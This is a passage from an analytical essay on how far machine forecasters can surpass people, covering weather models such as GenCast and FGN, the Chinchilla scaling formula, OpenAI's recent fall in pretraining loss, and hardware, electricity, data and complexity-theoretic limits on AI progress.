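Sotala's best evidence is that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants in the same tournament predicted events 100 days ahead. The other participants were far from the limit of accuracy, and nothing suggests that the superforecasters had reached it, but the result doesn't show how much further anyone could improve. Benthall points out that rewriting code can't supply missing data, and the same is true of running a larger simulation, which also needs good measurements.

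Some events may be impossible to predict. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. No analyst in 1875 could have predicted that they would be male. Sotala, drawing on the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, answers that the consequences of a shock may be predictable even if the shock isn't. For example, a forecaster who failed to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001 might still have predicted whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

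### Alexander's three comparisons

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander replies to Reeves and gives about 70% odds that machines will end up far ahead of the best people. He points out that knowing which football teams were playing, and how good they were, reduced the typical error by only 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4. The market's extra knowledge therefore helped half as much as knowing the teams and their quality, which makes 3% look less trivial.

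The limit on how well football can be predicted also doesn't apply to politics. On Metaculus's questions, mostly about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the football markets beat it by only 0.04. Some political questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, so the larger gap doesn't show that the professionals can still improve.

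Alexander then guesses how good a machine could get on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Each guess assumes that the best machine will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before:

- **Markets.** The machine gains as much as markets gained over simple formulas.
- **Elite teams.** It gains as much as Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, gained over ordinary superforecasters.
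- **Chess.** The best chess programs can now give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. He treats that as three times the gap between a world champion and an average grandmaster, and so as three times Samotsvety's lead over the professionals.

He also calculates the average probability such a machine would give to events that happen when the market probability is 50%. For a well-calibrated forecaster, that average determines the Brier score, shown in the last column. The market's score on such questions is 0.25.

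| Comparison | Highest score | Average probability given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| Elite teams | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

These averages make the machine sound less useful than it would be. A machine could average about 62% by giving half of these events a 75% chance and the other half a 25% chance. Three-quarters of the events that happen would come from the first group, so the average is

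0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% = 62.5%.

Anyone using the forecasts would see the market's 50% move by 25 points every time, usually in the right direction.

Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the inputs are very rough. Some of the scores are guesses, and Alexander relied increasingly on AI for the arithmetic. Samotsvety's published record suggests a score of 50, but a reviewer thought 40 more realistic. A score of 40 would shrink the team's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5 and lower the second estimate from 65 to 45. The third would fall even further. In chess, both players can see the whole board and nothing happens by chance, so a machine's lead there is little evidence of how well anyone could predict an election. The three results are better read as examples of a moderate improvement than as estimates of a limit.

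### Weather

Weather forecasting provides firmer evidence because forecasters can check huge numbers of predictions and physics gives an independent reason to expect a limit. Nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly, and small errors grow. If errors doubled every two days, doubling the accuracy of the measurements would extend a forecast by only two days, and extending it by two weeks would require measurements 128 times as accurate. In practice, errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster, so each improvement gains less time than the last. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at roughly two weeks. Beyond that, a forecaster can do little better than give the averages for the season.

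For decades the best weather forecasts came from simulating the physics many times from slightly different starting points. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019 against ENS, the leading system of this kind. Their measure works like a Brier score added up over every possible threshold, such as whether the temperature will be below 10 degrees, below 11 and so on. The network was more accurate on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. The largest gains, often 10% to 30%, came in the first three to five days. For the highest temperature within a region, its lead was about 25% at first and had almost disappeared by the eighth day.

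GenCast's successor, FGN, shows the same pattern. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports that this larger model was 6.5% more accurate than GenCast on average, but its advantage for wind speed shrank from about 10% at short range to 1% or 2% at long range. FGN predicted a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) likewise reports that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

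These networks also need little computation to run. A set of physical simulations typically takes hours on a supercomputer. GenCast produces one 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single AI chip, and FGN takes just under a minute. At the chip's top speed of about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, an FGN forecast takes less than 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in half a minute. FGN consists of four networks, and training each one took 490 chip-days. That comes to at most about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/200 of the computation used to train Llama 3.1-405B. But the networks still depend on physical models, which help estimate the current weather each forecast starts from.

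So a network with a fixed design can clearly beat the best method people had built, and its advantage shrinks as the forecast approaches the limit that chaos theory predicts. Better information can still help before that point. *WeatherNext 3* describes a newer model that uses recent satellite images directly and learns from weather stations. RTTNews' *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026) reports Google's claim that the model's rainfall forecasts are 60% better than its predecessor's. The model is also 2.4 times larger, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement.

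### What a small gain is worth

A small gain in accuracy can matter a great deal if it changes a decision. Suppose preparing for a cyclone costs a town $1 million, and being hit without preparation costs it $100 million. The town should prepare whenever the chance of a hit is above 1%. If the true chance is 2% but the forecast is 0.5%, the town won't prepare, and its expected loss will be $2 million instead of $1 million. Yet the bad forecast worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.0002.

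Price and colleagues used the same ratio of costs to measure the value of cyclone forecasts, on a scale from relying on historical averages to knowing the future perfectly. GenCast's forecasts were worth 11% more than those of ENS one day ahead, 38% more three days ahead and 106% more five days ahead.

Small advantages also add up over many decisions. Gardner (2026) says in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that someone whose forecasts are consistently a few percent better than most people's can make billions on the stock market. A gambler with a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet will lose almost half of them, but has less than a one in a thousand chance of being behind after 1,000 equal bets. Goel and colleagues doubt that gains of a few percent matter much in politics or business, where important events are rare and a forecast is only one uncertain part of a decision. Their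 doubt seems right for a company deciding whether to launch one product, but less so for an insurer that prices a million policies.

How much better than people a predictor could be will therefore vary by field. The possible improvement is probably small in sports where leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, and in markets where traders quickly use up any pattern they find. It may be larger where people have too much evidence to read, or where nobody has yet measured the right things. Alexander suggests that someone who understood AI and economics well enough could know almost for certain whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. That seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on future laws and elections.

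A machine that could forecast no further ahead than people might still outperform them by detecting changes sooner and revising its plans more often. Sotala points out that an expert game player can't plan a win from the first move but still beats a novice by responding better to each new position.

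## Whether scaling and hardware limits will stop progress

Machine forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters, so whether they pull far ahead will depend on how much the underlying models improve. Much of the models' improvement has come from training larger networks on more text. Each increase in size helps less than the one before, and some critics expect limits in chips, electricity or mathematics to end progress before machines match people in general intelligence.

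### The Chinchilla formula

As networks and datasets grow, log loss falls in a regular way that researchers call a scaling law. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 language models and fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

L is the log loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The N term is the error from too small a network, and the D term is the error from too little text. E is the uncertainty of the text itself, which remains however large N and D become. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists the published constants: A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392, b = 0.2849 and E = 1.693.

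Hoffmann's team used its results to design Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives its loss as

1.693 + 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849 ≈ 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.920.

Making both the network and the dataset ten times larger takes 100 times as much training computation. Doing so divides the second term by 10^0.3392, or 2.18, and the third by 10^0.2849, or 1.93.

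| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Error from network size | Error from amount of text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.920 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.039 | 0.074 | 1.806 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.018 | 0.038 | 1.749 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.693 |

The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.11, and the second lowers it by 0.06. Each increase roughly halves the remaining distance to the floor.

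Small gains can still matter because they add up over a long text. If a model's loss falls by 0.01 per token, its total loss on a 1,000-token passage falls by 10, and it gives the passage a probability about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times higher. How useful that is depends on which tokens the model predicts better, since predicting the decisive step in a proof matters more than choosing between two synonyms.

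The floor is also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, put it at about 1.82, which differs from the original estimate by more than the gain from the first hundredfold increase. It also reports that the models in the original study had 70 million to a little over 16 billion parameters, so every row of the table extrapolates beyond them.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Most large models before Chinchilla were trained on far less text per parameter. Developers now often go well past 20, because a smaller network trained for longer is cheaper to run.

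### From plateau to acceleration

Late in 2024 it looked as if larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites press reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large runs. Price was another reason to keep models small. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its largest model and $15 for its mid-sized one, so it had little reason to release a larger model if it could make the smaller one almost as good.

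Chips were also scarce. Transformer reports an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them. A company would need ten times as much computing power each year to make its training runs 100 times larger every two years.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity, or average log loss, of the company's models before any reasoning training. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a model that scored about 0.76.

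The loss did not fall steadily. The blogger thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of 13 models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a ratio of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

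We can't use the scaling formula to calculate how much extra computation would have produced this progress, because nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. If each hundredfold increase in computation halves the distance to the floor, as in the table, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about ten times as much computation with a floor of 0.40, and about 300 times as much with a floor of 0.65. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the figures but would like to see them plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, we can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods and data.

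### Why the loss fell faster

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the work. But it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the acceleration needs no help from AI at all. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, and in about March 2026 it released a model that its president described as the product of two years of research. It also had computing power that it had not yet used for larger runs. On this view, a backlog of ordinary improvements arrived at once, and progress should slow when the backlog runs out. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the fast pace could continue. The figures so far fit both explanations.

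The evidence for a large contribution from AI is stronger at Anthropic, though METR measured capability scores instead of loss. METR's central estimate is that progress there recently doubled in speed, but the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up.

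In a thread on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Most of METR's key evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't confidently choose between the two explanations.

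### How far to trust the figures

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the way OpenAI measured loss. With GPT-4o, the company changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 270. The average loss per token is 0.90 if the old tokenizer splits the file into 300 tokens, but 1.00 if the new one splits it into 270 longer tokens, even though the model predicts the file equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would have made newer models look worse. That could explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4, in which case the sevenfold ratio is too high, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026.

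The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. All the models predicted the same text, so a few unusually hard files would raise every score but have little effect on comparisons between models. But one company's code may not be representative of text in general. Microsoft has since reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, using the same test set and tokenizer, which is close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

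The larger problem is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

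| Model | Approximate loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but reasoning training made o1 and o3 much more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower. So progress can continue while loss stays about the same, as it did at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025.

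Techkoll reports that the main capability indices have not accelerated to match the fall in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that these scores also depend on how well a model uses the tokens it writes before answering. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in that skill before 2026 and mainly in prediction since.

### Dettmers and Fu on chips

Even if larger runs still help, engineers may not be able to keep enlarging them. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let language models run with fewer bits per number, argues in his December 2025 post *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that people who expect general intelligence forget that computing is a physical process.

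Dettmers argues that the resources needed to move data to a processor rise with the square of the distance. Steady improvement in AI has also required exponentially growing resources. Chips supplied some of that growth, but he thinks that graphics processors stopped getting much better for their price in about 2018, apart from improvements that engineers can make only once. One such improvement is using fewer bits for each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 roughly doubles a chip's speed each time, but only two more halvings are possible before a single bit is left. Dettmers expected one or two more years of useful scaling.

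Dan Fu, who leads low-level chip software at Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case that developers badly underuse the chips they have, and that designing software and hardware together could improve performance by another order of magnitude. According to Plushcap's *Research POV*, a digest of the same post, leading training runs often reach only about 20% of their chips' potential performance.

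Raising chip utilization from 20% to 100% would therefore give a fivefold gain at most, so the rest of Fu's order of magnitude has to come from elsewhere. Engineers may not achieve even the full fivefold gain, because chips stand idle partly due to the slow movement of data that Dettmers complains about.

Chips have not reached their efficiency limit either. In a 2023 study of conventional processors, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI added up the minimum energy for switching transistors, driving the wires between them and replacing leaked charge. They estimated a ceiling of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times better than the chips of the time. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach that ceiling in about 15 years. The ceiling is almost 100 times the brain's efficiency at Carlsmith's central estimate, but this comparison is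 rough because four-bit operations are very imprecise and we don't know how much precision a brain's signals need.

Dettmers makes a good case that hardware will improve more slowly and at greater cost. To show that general intelligence won't happen, he would also have to show that it needs more computation than engineers will be able to supply. Existing models run on less computation than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Dettmers also expects a general intelligence to do physical work, which requires robots and expensive data on handling objects, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as general intelligence. He expects scaling to remain useful for one or two years, until late 2027 at the latest, so the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 doesn't contradict his forecast. Whether scaling still helps after that will be a better test.

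### Electricity and text

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of cooling and other equipment. If training achieves 40% of that speed, finishing a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days takes

10²⁸ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.9 million chips.

Together they draw about 4 gigawatts, as much as four large nuclear reactors produce. At the 20% utilization that Fu complains about, the run would need 8 gigawatts. With chips ten times as efficient, 4 gigawatts would be enough for 10²⁹ FLOP.

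Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Delays within the computer | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Electricity is the tightest constraint, but it still allows a training run 400 times as large as Grok 4's. Latency is also a constraint because training has to adjust the weights in sequence, and each adjustment takes time however many chips a company adds.

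Text could run short sooner than the table suggests. In another 2024 study, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the supply of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for its quality and for repeated use. They expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on D tokens takes

6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP,

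so 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The table's higher figure for data also counts images, video and sound. Text that models write themselves could add to the supply. Poor synthetic text could teach a model its own mistakes, but in mathematics and programming a computer can check the answers, so developers can produce reliable material without more human writing.

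The cost of training will probably slow growth as well. If the largest training run cost $1 billion today and the price tripled every year, it would cost $81 billion in four years and more than $2 trillion in seven. Training computation can't keep growing fivefold a year for long after 2030 unless AI earns enough to pay for it. Slower growth would also leave less computing power for experiments, which could slow the development of better methods.

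### A proof that learning is intractable

More chips wouldn't help if the problem itself were too hard. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that no practical procedure can learn human-like cognition from data.

In the proof, an engineer can collect as many examples as needed of situations and how people behave in them. The engineer wants a method for finding a program, no longer than a chosen length, that behaves appropriately in new situations. The program only has to do slightly better than chance. The method counts as tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

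Van Rooij and colleagues show that such a method would also solve a problem that earlier research had proved extremely hard. In that problem, one receives data and must decide whether some short program fits them perfectly or no short program can predict them better than chance. Someone with the engineer's method could run it on the data and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. Efficient randomised programs could then solve every problem in the class NP, which includes thousands of scheduling and puzzle-solving problems for which nobody has found a fast general solution. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

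The conclusion depends on which data the method has to handle. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Michael Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about that data. The proof treats human behaviour as if it could follow any pattern, including the artificial ones that make the earlier problem hard. People's actual behaviour follows particular patterns, which a method may learn well even if it fails on the artificial data. Similarly, deciding whether a long logical formula can be true is hard in the worst case, yet engineers routinely use programs that do it for formulas with millions of variables.

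Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn. It would also have to take into account which patterns a particular learning system learns easily, because those determine whether the system can learn from a realistic amount of data.

This reply seems right, and there is another gap between the theorem and its conclusion. The theorem describes how the time required grows with problem size, but it doesn't give the number of FLOP a human-sized mind would need. Van Rooij and colleagues regard existing systems as decoys that only look human-like, and a model can pass familiar tests and fail elsewhere. But their theorem is meant to rule out even a program that does slightly better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the broad success of language models. A machine also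 doesn't have to think like a person to prove theorems or forecast elections better than people do.

### Limits below and above human level

If the intractability argument were correct, it would keep machines below human level whatever hardware they had. The floor in the Chinchilla formula would not keep them below human level at predicting text, because even small models from 2019 already do that better than people. The energy limits of conventional chips also look too distant to keep machines below people, unless the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith thinks likely.

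A shortage of data could stop progress in some fields before hardware limits do. A company that wants to teach a model to choose research projects may see only a few hundred finish in a year, and buying more electricity won't make them finish sooner. People learn such judgement from few examples, and machines may remain worse at it until someone finds a method that needs as little data.

Engineers still have plenty of room to improve models on tasks where more examples or checkable answers are available. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computation than outsiders had assumed, under 10²⁶ FLOP each. A run at Epoch AI's limit for 2030 would use 2,000 times that amount. By the Chinchilla formula, that increase would cut the remaining distance to the floor by about two-thirds, before counting better methods or reasoning training.

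Companies may also slow down before they reach any of these limits. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures partly to propose that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan prefers limits based on several measures, because developers could respond to a limit on loss by relying more on reinforcement learning. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks over concerns about self-improvement.
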